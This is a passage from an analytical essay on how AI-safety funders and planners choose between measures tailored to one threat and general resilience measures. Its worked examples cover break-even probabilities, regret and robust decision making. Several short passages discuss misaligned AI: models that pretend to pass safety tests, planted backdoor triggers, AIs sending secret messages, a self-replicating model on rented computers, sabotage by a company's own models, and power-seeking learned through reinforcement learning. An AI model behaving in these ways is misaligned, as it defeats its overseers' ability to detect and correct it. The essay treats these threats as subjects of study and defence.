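The AI Futures Project also thinks people should act on their best guess when they are uncertain. In early March 2020, some people considered a global Covid-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about, even though the virus was already spreading fast. The example is a reason not to wait for certainty, but spare hospital beds and mask stockpiles, bought years earlier with no particular virus in mind, would also have helped.

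Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the comparison with electricity because earlier technologies assisted human thought, while AI imitates it. Yet it allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow defensive work while adversaries improve their attacks. So people who disagree about AI's future can support some of the same measures, as Narayanan and Kapoor hoped.

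### Lessons from fire and electricity

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind OpenAI, gave its reasons for investing in resilience. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* draws them from the history of technology. Fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders after Edison's power station lit up Manhattan in 1882, but independent testing, wiring standards and circuit breakers eventually made it safe enough for a child to use. In both cases, safety came from many protections that different people and institutions built over time.

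According to Zaremba, OpenAI's early team thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". Its resilience programme, which was finalising more than $130 million in grants, begins with four areas:

- Biological threats, especially engineered pandemics.
- Cyberattacks on critical systems.
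- The safety of AI models themselves, including human control over them.
- The effects of AI on young people.

All four are named areas of risk, so the programme hedges mostly by spreading effort over several threats, and the foundation plans to add other areas. Some of the work is more general within its area. For example, the foundation favours biological defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which would help even against a virus that nobody had predicted.

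The analogies are weak because they include only technologies whose accidents people survived. Zaremba concedes that AI is moving much faster, so resilience to it has to develop within years, whereas resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades. Zaremba's answer is to build the protections alongside the technology. That deals with the problem of speed if money can make institutions develop faster, but it doesn't deal with permanent harm, so the foundation has good reason to fund model safety as well.

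OpenAI also has an interest in persuading the public that much of the work of making AI safe lies outside AI companies. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Bernardi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years earlier.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, makes a case for resilience that might persuade even a government that cares more about competition than about AI safety. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) builds on Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems. The parts of these systems interact in unexpected ways and are so closely connected that people have little time to respond when something fails. Companies and governments are now adding AI agents to systems like these. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to cause regular losses, and thinks countries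 should judge their success with AI by the benefits that remain after subtracting those losses.

Suppose country A starts using advanced AI two years before country B. Each gains 100 billion dollars a year from it, but accidents cost A 40 billion a year and B, which has prepared better, only 20 billion. After A has used AI for $t$ years, its total net gain is $60t$ billion dollars and B's is $80(t-2)$ billion. B catches up eight years after A starts, when both have gained 480 billion, and stays ahead from then on.

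The example assumes that A's early lead doesn't grow. If A could use its AI to build much better AI, or to gain a military advantage, B might never catch up. Jackson also concentrates on futures between abundance and extinction, in which the typical accident costs millions or billions of dollars. This leaves out extinction, which is David Krueger's main concern.

Jackson thinks debate about AI has focused too much on the extremes, and that countries will make bad decisions if they ignore the futures in between. He also expects resilience to matter more as accidents become more severe and spread more easily, to the point where a country's survival might depend on it. Resilience has a practical advantage over MIRI's proposed treaty, because a country can benefit from it without waiting for its rivals to cooperate. However, a country that feels well protected may use AI more recklessly.

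### Building state capacity before the threat is known

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare for AI without first deciding which danger is most likely. They make four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to respond.
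- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such important military uses.
- The institutions they need for this will take years to build.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend some of the same measures, but they expect change to be slow, whereas Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready in case it is fast.

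Much of the preparation involves information and staff. AI companies would report their safety tests to a government office, which would learn to interpret them before an emergency. The US government proposed a similar rule and later abandoned it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, better pay for government experts and a reserve of private-sector specialists for crises.

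Advocates of general resilience want rules that officials can update quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading model. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill, while a regulator could have updated its own definition much faster.

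The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation. They say a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would easily justify a measure's cost, even if the other 95 per cent was a chance of achieving nothing. But a funder could say the same about alignment research or DNA screening. The argument may justify more government spending on all of these, but it gives a foundation no basis for dividing a fixed sum. A researcher who joins a government agency is also no longer available to an alignment team.

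Governments might also abuse their new capacity or regulate too soon. Winter and Bullock reply that most of the measures they propose, such as collecting information and hiring experts, offer few opportunities for abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because of this danger, though they acknowledge that a loss of control over AI, or a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, would call for quick and decisive action by the executive.

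In Mengesha and colleagues' scenario of a model that copies itself onto rented computers, a government that followed this advice might have experts who understood the danger but lack the legal power to order a shutdown. Conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock support, could help fill this gap. They take effect only when a specified event occurs, so a legislature could debate the power calmly in advance and limit its use. But the legislature would need at least a rough threat model to choose the event.

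## Positions between the two

Most organisations do some of both. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes three layers of defence: preventing the release of a dangerous AI system, stopping a local catastrophe from becoming global, and stopping a global catastrophe from becoming permanent. The charity thinks donors have neglected the later layers. It gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. It still sees a crucial role for alignment research.

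Founders Pledge calls its resilience work "threat-agnostic" but defines it by the "takeover threshold", the level of ability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. One idea on its list, offering misaligned AI systems some resources in return for cooperation, would do nothing against a terrorist. Other ideas, such as general disaster preparedness, would help against both misaligned AI and terrorists.

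### Planning for several degrees of difficulty

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out its strategy in March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that even the near future of AI is hard to predict, so the company would not bet on one view of how difficult it is to make advanced AI safe. It planned for three scenarios:

| Scenario | What would be true | Work that pays |
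|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are already mostly enough | Bringing forward AI's benefits; helping policymakers with shifts in power and other structural risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Finding safe ways to train powerful models, and spreading them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems far more capable than people | Showing that safety methods fail, and raising the alarm so that institutions prevent development |

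Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenario because it thought research was most likely to change the outcome there, which is the "affectable worlds" argument again. Its portfolio also hedges mostly over how hard one problem is, not over which catastrophe will happen, so a company could prepare for all three scenarios and still have no defence against an engineered pandemic.

Some work is useful in every scenario. Better tests of a model's safety would reassure people in the optimistic scenario, catch dangerous models in the intermediate one, and supply the evidence for a halt in the pessimistic one. But Anthropic admitted that the worst scenarios might look like the best until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test of its behaviour could be safe, or it could be good at pretending. To tell the difference, Anthropic made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic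 interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, so its hedge across scenarios depended partly on one line of research.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought current models were "pretty well aligned", but that this said little about the hard scenarios. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three causes:

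- Training on huge amounts of text might produce a misaligned model by itself. He had put this at 5–10 per cent, and lowered it to 1–5 per cent because larger models had not shown the problem.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a malicious character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15 per cent). Researchers had seen this happen, but only in forms that were easy to detect.
- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, might reward a model for seeking power (20–25 per cent). Companies had done little training of this kind.

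Two years of mostly good news had therefore ruled out very little of what worried him most. Under its 2023 plan, Anthropic would shift effort to structural risks if models trained on long tasks turned out to be safe even when researchers inspected their internal workings. It would concentrate on stopping development if inspection kept finding hidden misalignment that nobody could remove.

### What Anthropic plans for now

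The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is organised by type of danger, not by degree of difficulty. It hedges across a short list of four named threats and sets thresholds for them. The threats are AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps well-funded teams invent new ones, misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and AI that greatly accelerates research.

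Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* explains why it includes sabotage by the company's own models among its risks. The damage could be nearly as great as from the worst risks, and sabotage becomes plausible once models can do the work of Anthropic's scientists. The company also expects that addressing this risk will give it early practice with problems it will face later. A sceptic about forecasts could accept this last reason, since practice may be useful even if the threat model is wrong.

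A short list of threat models is only safe if it leaves out nothing important. One of the eight numbered claims in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is "Threat modeling is sufficient". That report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that the filters had been off for contractor chats for eleven months, which shows that a developer can identify a threat and still leave the defence against it switched off.

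Anthropic still plans for the pessimistic scenario, but its commitments are weaker. In earlier versions of the policy, it promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The 2026 policy drops that promise on the grounds that if one company paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says the company, which he runs, would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's belief, which outsiders will find harder to check than a threshold.

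Anthropic has acted on a forecast at least once. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in releases protects the public against several kinds of misuse at once, but does less about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

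### Splitting a budget among worldviews

Holden Karnofsky proposed a different mix while leading Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that had to choose among causes as varied as AI risk, global health and farm animal welfare. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He recommends putting significant resources behind every worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

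He begins with the case against hedging. A malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. The campaigns are 10,000 times better if the two years are equally valuable and worthless if hens don't matter, so the two causes are unlikely to be about equally good. A funder who wants the highest expected value should therefore back its best guess, and unlike an investor, it has no special reason to fear a total loss.

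Karnofsky's reply depends on how much good extra money does. He guessed that in a cause like AI risk, ten times as much money from his foundation would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Spending everything on the best does $2 \times 5 = 10$ units of good, while an even split does $9 + 5 = 14$. If the best worldview is $k$ times as good as each of the others, concentrating beats the even split when $2k > 9 + k$, or $k > 9$.

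The objection that diversification sacrifices expected value fails in this example, but it succeeds if one worldview has a high enough expected value relative to the others. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh his argument. He doubts that such differences are real because he distrusts the calculations behind them. He compares this attitude to cluster thinking, which weighs the conclusions of several models.

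Another of his arguments can lead a funder to accept less expected value by the funder's own estimate. Before knowing who will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should fund some of the others' favourite causes. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much for their own cause, and everyone else would gain far more. The argument is most persuasive when people disagree about values. AI safety planners disagree largely about facts, such as how likely misalignment is, and one side may be mistaken. But they also disagree about values, including how much weight to give people not yet born.

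A foundation that already employs someone in each field can also expand quickly when its best guess changes. It can learn more from its results too, because if ten long shots all fail, something is probably wrong with its judgement, whereas one failure is weak evidence of that. As Karnofsky says, none of this applies to a person giving $100,000 a year. His later *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing capital into "buckets" according to how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake under it, and what a fair agreement between them would require.

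The foundation with 100 million dollars could apply this within AI safety by giving one budget to staff who think misalignment is the main danger, another to staff who fear engineered pandemics, and a third to staff who think nobody can name the threat. The third group would pay for the national emergency centre. The foundation would concentrate if one group's projects looked many times better than the rest, or if that group could keep spending more without achieving less per dollar. If the first two groups' predictions kept failing, the third group's budget should grow.

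### Preparing for many challenges

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) oppose what they call an "all or nothing" view of alignment. On that view, alignment is the only thing worth funding, because failure would permanently disempower humanity and success would provide an AI that could solve every other problem.

Their own argument starts from the expectation that AI capable of replacing human researchers will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human thought and most institutions move no faster than they do now. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24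 hours would have been much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the resulting problems and opportunities under ten headings, including AI takeover, new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, the rights of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and "unknown unknowns". Aligned AI would come too late to help with some of these. For example, rivals might agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but once one of them has won, it would have little reason to agree.

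This lets planners ask, for each problem, whether people could leave it to aligned superintelligence later without losing anything. A cure for a rare disease can probably wait, but a rule that keeps one company from controlling all the most advanced chips probably can't.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would fund both measures aimed at specific problems and measures that help more generally. Spreading data centres across democratic countries would mainly guard against concentrated power, and early work on property law in space would mainly help with disputes over space. They also want AI tools that help groups make better decisions, fewer bureaucratic obstacles to governments' use of AI, and officials who understand what may be coming, all of which would help even with a problem nobody has foreseen.

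The plan still relies on a forecast. If AI changes society as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have time to learn by trial and error, and much of the early preparation will be wasted. A one-in-two chance of takeover, which Christiano suggests for development at full speed, would still leave about half the value of preparing for a world in which humans stay in control. To justify spending everything on alignment, a planner would also need evidence that the next dollar does more good there. Repeated surprises would favour the decision-making tools over the projects for particular challenges.

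### One defence for misuse and misalignment

Richard Ngo would rather merge threats than add to the list. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* he argues that once AI systems act for themselves, a person will misuse one by telling it to go away and do something. From then on, events will look much as they would if the AI had chosen the goal itself. He finds similar technical problems on both sides:

| Misaligned AI | Human misuse |
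|---|---|
| Monitoring what the AI does | Monitoring what users do with it |
| Detecting a model that will turn against people later | Detecting a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model |
| Stopping AIs from sending each other secret messages that lead to harm | Stopping people from writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards |

Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. Defenders usually wouldn't need to know which members were in charge. For example, under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. DNA screening could also guard against both, since a supplier that checks the sequence can refuse an order whether it comes from a terrorist or an AI.

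The merger works better for detecting an attack than for removing its cause. Training can improve an AI's goals but not a terrorist's, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a more obedient AI could make the terrorist more dangerous. Ngo also distinguishes small groups from large ones such as states. As with bioweapons, the right policy on open release may depend on whether a funder fears small groups or large ones more.

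Researchers can test part of Ngo's claim by building a detector using models with planted triggers, then checking whether it also catches models that became misaligned during training. If it did, a funder could concentrate on one programme and cover two families of threat. If it didn't, the funder would have to pay for separate detectors, or put more into emergency measures that work even when detection fails.

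## A worked comparison of the two strategies

A funder who can't cover every threat with one detector has to choose between tailored and general measures, and the choice depends on quantities that nobody knows well. A small model with invented numbers can show which quantities matter most. It can also test the common argument that planners who don't trust the probabilities should hedge rather than bet on one threat.

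Suppose that one of three equally harmful catastrophes will happen, and that a funder has enough money for one measure to reduce the harm. Threat A is the funder's best guess, perhaps a takeover by misaligned AI. Threat B is another known threat, perhaps an engineered pandemic. Threat C is something nobody has foreseen. The table gives the probability of each threat and the share of its harm that each measure would avert. The numbers are made up for illustration.

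| | Threat A | Threat B | Threat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Measure tailored to A | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| General measure | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The tailored measure averts $0.5 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 5 = 42.5$ per cent of the expected harm, and the general measure averts 35 per cent. A funder who maximises expected value should therefore concentrate on A, even though the tailored measure has a 50 per cent chance of averting only 5 per cent of the harm.

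### The break-even probability

Let $p$ be the probability of A, $t$ the tailored measure's effect in A, $s$ its effect elsewhere, and $b$ the general measure's effect. The two measures are equally good when $pt + (1-p)s = b$. Solving for $p$ gives the break-even probability:

$$p = \frac{b - s}{t - s} = \frac{35 - 5}{80 - 5} = 0.40$$

The tailored measure is better if the probability of A is above 40 per cent, and the general measure is better if it is below. Two people who put A at 45 and 90 per cent should therefore both buy the tailored measure. The split between B and C makes no difference here, because each measure works equally well against both. A funder who worries about surprises should switch to the general measure only if that worry lowers their probability for A to below 40 per cent.

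The break-even point depends on how well the measures work. If the tailored measure averted 60 per cent of the harm in A instead of 80, the break-even point would rise to about 55 per cent, and the funder should buy the general measure. If the general measure averted only 20 per cent, the break-even point would fall to 20 per cent. People who agree about the threats can therefore still disagree about what to fund, because they expect different results from the defences.

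Severity matters even more. If A would do $k$ times as much harm as B or C, the break-even becomes:

$$p = \frac{b - s}{(b - s) + k(t - b)}$$

With $k = 10$, this is $30/480$, or 6.25 per cent. A funder could think a takeover quite unlikely and still be right to concentrate on it. David Krueger's argument about extinction follows this logic. But the same logic applies to any threat much worse than the others. If C were ten times as harmful as A and B, the general measure would avert nearly twice as much expected harm as the tailored one.

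### Rules that use no probabilities

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, the funder may want a decision rule that doesn't need them. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) is a precedent for comparing such rules on a single model. It compares expected utility with precautionary and robust approaches for risks such as abrupt climate change, where nobody knows what level of stress will trigger the change.

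The worst-case rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The tailored measure averts only 5 per cent of the harm if B or C happens, while the general measure averts 35 per cent whatever happens, so this rule favours the general measure. That result depends on the general measure working against C, which nobody can test in advance. If the general measure also averted only 5 per cent of the harm from C, the two would tie under this rule.

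The rule can even favour concentrating if the threats differ in severity. Suppose A would do 150 units of harm, and B and C would do 100 each. The tailored measure would leave at most 95 units of harm, in B or C, while the general measure would leave at most 97.5, in A. A funder who considers only the worst case would therefore prefer the tailored measure once A is about one and a half times as bad as the others.

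Another rule is based on regret, which *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines as the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. The minimax regret rule, from the statistician L. J. Savage, selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the funder buys the general measure and A happens, the regret is $80 - 35 = 45$ points. If the funder buys the tailored measure and B or C happens, the regret is $35 - 5 = 30$ points. The rule therefore favours the tailored measure, without using any probabilities.

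Now add a third option, a measure tailored to B that averts 80 per cent of the harm in B and 5 per cent elsewhere. The regrets, in percentage points, become:

| | Threat A | Threat B | Threat C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure tailored to A | 0 | 75 | 30 | 75 |
| Measure tailored to B | 75 | 0 | 30 | 75 |
| General measure | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The general measure now wins, although neither of the original measures has changed and the funder doesn't buy the new one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare this to an election in which a new candidate changes which of the existing candidates wins. They consider this a serious fault, since anyone listing policies has to decide somewhat arbitrarily where one policy ends and another begins. They also think regret is the wrong criterion for global catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect were going to make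 the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, no choice would involve regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

Lempert and his co-authors defend the use of regret by arguing that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. That may matter to a government minister, but it seems a weak reason for a foundation to change its mind when someone describes an option it won't take.

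If the funder can divide the money, and half the money does half as much good, a mixture reduces the largest regret. Using only the two original options, a split of 60 per cent to the tailored measure and 40 per cent to the general one averts 62 per cent of the harm in A and 17 per cent elsewhere. The largest regret falls to 18 points. The mixture averts 39.5 per cent of the expected harm, so the funder gives up 3 points of expected value in exchange for the lower regret.

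A satisficing rule asks for a result that is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso 2011) describes a version called robust satisficing, in which the decision-maker chooses the option that will be good enough in the widest set of circumstances. If the funder is satisfied with averting 30 per cent of the harm, the general measure succeeds against all three threats and the tailored measure only against A. But if averting less than half would still leave an unacceptable disaster, the general measure fails against all three, while the tailored measure still succeeds against A. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold of this kind to a regret measure because adding an option can't change which of the others pass, though the funder still has to choose the threshold.

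Distrust of probabilities therefore favours hedging only in combination with something else, such as a strong aversion to the worst result, a modest target or a particular list of options. A funder can distrust every exact figure and still concentrate. If the evidence puts A between 45 and 70 per cent, the tailored measure has the higher expected value across the whole range. If the range is 30 to 60 per cent, the tailored measure averts between 27.5 and 50 per cent of the expected harm. A cautious funder might then prefer the general measure's 35 per cent, but a bolder one might not.

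### Testing plans against many futures

The three-threat example leaves out most of what a real planner is unsure about, including how well each measure would work. Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making at RAND for problems with many such unknowns. They argue that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong, so analysts should use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. The computer tests each plan against these scenarios and searches for the conditions in which the plan fails. People then use those failures to design a better plan and run it through the same tests.

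The aim is a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, and by the standards of people with different values. Such plans usually adapt as new information arrives. In the invented example, the funder might buy the tailored measure but agree in advance to switch if new evidence lowered the probability of A to below 40 per cent.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on the problem of how to grow the world economy through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. One plan, No Increase, would keep pollution from rising relative to economic output in both rich and poor countries after 2010. It looked robust at first. The computer then searched for the plan's worst case from 500 random starting points and found a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past. In that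 future, sticking to the target destroyed those countries' economic growth.

The team responded with a plan called Safety Valve, which had the same target but relaxed it if the annual cost went above 1 per cent of economic output. The computer found futures in which this plan failed too. In the worst one, relaxing the target let pollution grow until it caused waves of epidemics that killed many people, although the same rule had saved the economy in another future.

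Probabilities came in only at the last step. Safety Valve did badly in 51 of 2,278 scenarios, and a plan with fixed targets did best on average in those 51. Lempert and colleagues calculated that decision-makers should prefer Safety Valve unless they thought each of the 51 failures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the other scenarios, which would give the failures a combined probability of just under one in five. Like the 40 per cent in the invented example, this is how likely a future must be before people should change their plan.

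The team also asked other RAND experts to think of surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. Including one of these, a sudden technological advance, lowered the odds needed to abandon the plan from nearly ten to about five. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time, or a more flexible model, the experts would have found surprises that cast real doubt on the plan. A computer can search a huge number of combinations, but only of factors that someone has put into the model, and Threat C may involve a factor that nobody has included.

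*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that what makes a choice right may differ from the best way of reaching it. Expected value might be the correct standard for a government's choices even if its officials do better with a method like robust decision making than by maximising expected value from their best estimates. Similarly, acting out of love for your family will usually lead to good decisions, whereas calculating the expected value of each kindness would make you cold and your family distrustful. The argument is plausible for large institutions, whose members often can't agree on a single set of probabilities. But there is little direct evidence that robust decision making leads to better long-term decisions, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too new for anyone to have observed the long-run results.

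### Choosing scenarios is also a way of weighting them

The main objection to robust decision making is that the choice of scenarios implicitly assigns probabilities. Suppose the funder refuses to estimate probabilities and instead averages the results over a list of scenarios. With one scenario for each threat, the tailored measure averts an average of $(80 + 5 + 5)/3 = 30$ per cent of the harm, less than the general measure's 35 per cent. Now suppose an analyst divides the takeover scenario into a sudden version and a gradual one. The tailored measure's average rises to $(80 + 80 + 5 + 5)/4 = 42.5$ per cent, and it wins. The ranking has changed without any new evidence because half the scenarios on the list are now takeovers, which has the same effect as giving A a probability of 50 per cent.

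Real lists of scenarios can be lopsided too. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. They concede that the choice of scenarios also acts as a hidden weighting in their own 2026 pilot, which applies several decision rules to AI crises.

Researchers in water planning have run into the same difficulty. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that analyses described as not weighting scenarios still contain hidden assumptions about how far each uncertain factor can vary and whether the factors vary independently. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) describes earlier evidence of the problem as anecdotal and develops a way to measure how much the choice of scenarios changes the ranking of options.

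Mogensen and Thorstad put the objection in philosophical terms. To say that a plan works in "more" futures than another, an analyst needs a way to measure the size of a set of futures, and that measure looks very much like a probability. They consider one solution, which is to test plans against different sets of probabilities instead of different futures. If no set is uniquely correct, counting the sets isn't the same as estimating how likely each is to be correct. But they note that people who use these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. The solution also fails when analysts count futures directly, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

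Lempert and colleagues have a more practical reply. They still use probabilities, but they first narrow the choice to a few well-designed plans and then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. Experts only have to agree on which side of a threshold a few important factors fall, not on a figure for every uncertain factor. Lempert and colleagues also advise analysts to include doubtful scenarios, because leaving out one that matters is a worse mistake than including one that could never happen.

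This reply works well for the search for failures. A single scenario is enough to show that a plan can fail, and ten copies of it would show nothing more. In the invented example, splitting the takeover into two versions changes the average but not the worst case or the largest regret. The reply is weaker at the final step. The calculation behind the odds of nearly ten treats all 51 failures as equally likely, and all the successes as equally likely, so a different sample of scenarios could have given a different figure. And if the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the experts still have to settle which is right.

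### What the evidence has to supply

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI policy and accepts that spending on prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk. He asks whether the next unit of effort would now do more good elsewhere, given that prevention will sometimes fail. Answering that question requires evidence about the same quantities that determine the result in the invented example.

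The comparison depends on three quantities. The first is $p$, the probability of the best-guess threat. Forecasters only need to say whether it is above or below the break-even point, which could be 40 per cent for one funder and 6.25 per cent for another who thinks the threat is ten times as bad as the rest. The second is $t$, how much a tailored measure would achieve if its threat model were right. The case for general measures depends most on the third, $b$, which is how much they would achieve, and especially on whether they would work against a misaligned AI or a threat nobody has named.

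The last is returns to scale, meaning how much a measure achieves with part of the money. If the funder splits the budget evenly between the measures tailored to A and B, and their effects are additive, each measure must achieve more than about 61 per cent of its full effect with half the money for the split to beat concentrating on A.

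## Deciding by one model or by many

In the three-threat example, the funder put every consideration into one model and funded whichever option ranked highest. Holden Karnofsky calls this sequence thinking. He contrasted it with cluster thinking in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a June 2014 essay about comparing charities with very different aims.

A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each answer and accepts the conclusion, however odd it looks. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X". A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs these results against each other. The perspectives might include expert opinion, the record of similar projects, and a detailed calculation such as the break-even formula.

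Both kinds of thinker can calculate expected values, and they may look at the same facts. They differ over how much one uncertain number should influence a decision. A sequence thinker lets a big enough number outweigh everything else. A cluster thinker limits the influence of each uncertain perspective, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing". A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty then counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The cluster thinker need not think the first claim improbable, because the limit applies to its effect on the decision.

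The limit depends on robustness, roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information and better thinking. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business you know little about goes public, which you guess has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Both have an expected value of $50, but a cluster thinker would be more hesitant about the second.

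Cluster thinkers often require more robust arguments for stranger actions, a practice Karnofsky calls "regression to normality." They can do this by treating "what seems normal is usually right" as one of the perspectives they weigh.

### A vaccine charity and a space charity

Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research might help humans settle in space. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each. They halve the vaccine figure once because the evidence may be too rosy, and again because the organisation may be less competent than it looks. They cut the space figure by 95 per cent because it is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, by 80 per cent because experts seem to prefer the vaccine charity, and by another 95 per cent because charities like the vaccine one have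 a better record.

That leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach if the estimate includes everyone who might ever live in space.

The cluster thinker considers the same points and picks the vaccine charity. This donor gives the calculation in favour of space only a little weight, because it could easily be wrong. The organisation's quality, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour vaccines, and the donor is fairly confident about each.

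Karnofsky also offers a rough formula for combining models. If model $i$ gives an estimate $e_i$ with uncertainty $u_i$ (a standard deviation), and the models' errors are normally distributed and independent, then:

$$\text{combined estimate} = \frac{\sum e_i/u_i^2}{\sum 1/u_i^2}$$

Suppose we calculate that a project is worth 1,000 units of good, give or take 1,000, but would expect 10, give or take 10, from the record of similar projects. Combining the two gives an estimate of about 10.1. If we had calculated a million, give or take a million, the combined estimate would be even closer to 10. But if we had calculated a million, give or take only 1,000, it would be about 110. The formula therefore holds down large estimates only when their uncertainty grows with their size. Karnofsky warns that the formula may be badly flawed.

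### Why several models might decide better

One bad probability estimate can badly distort the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson listed ten propositions that together imply signing up, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If all ten are at 80 per cent and independent, the chance that they all hold is about 11 per cent. If one of them should have been at one in 100,000, the chance falls to about one in 750,000. Leaving out a condition has the same effect, and mistakes like these usually make an unconventional plan look better than it is.

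AI safety plans can have the same weakness. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Dickens, 2026) lists eight conditions that Google DeepMind's plan depends on. For example, tests must reveal any dangerous abilities a model has, and AI short of superintelligence must be able to solve alignment. If each condition had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 per cent.

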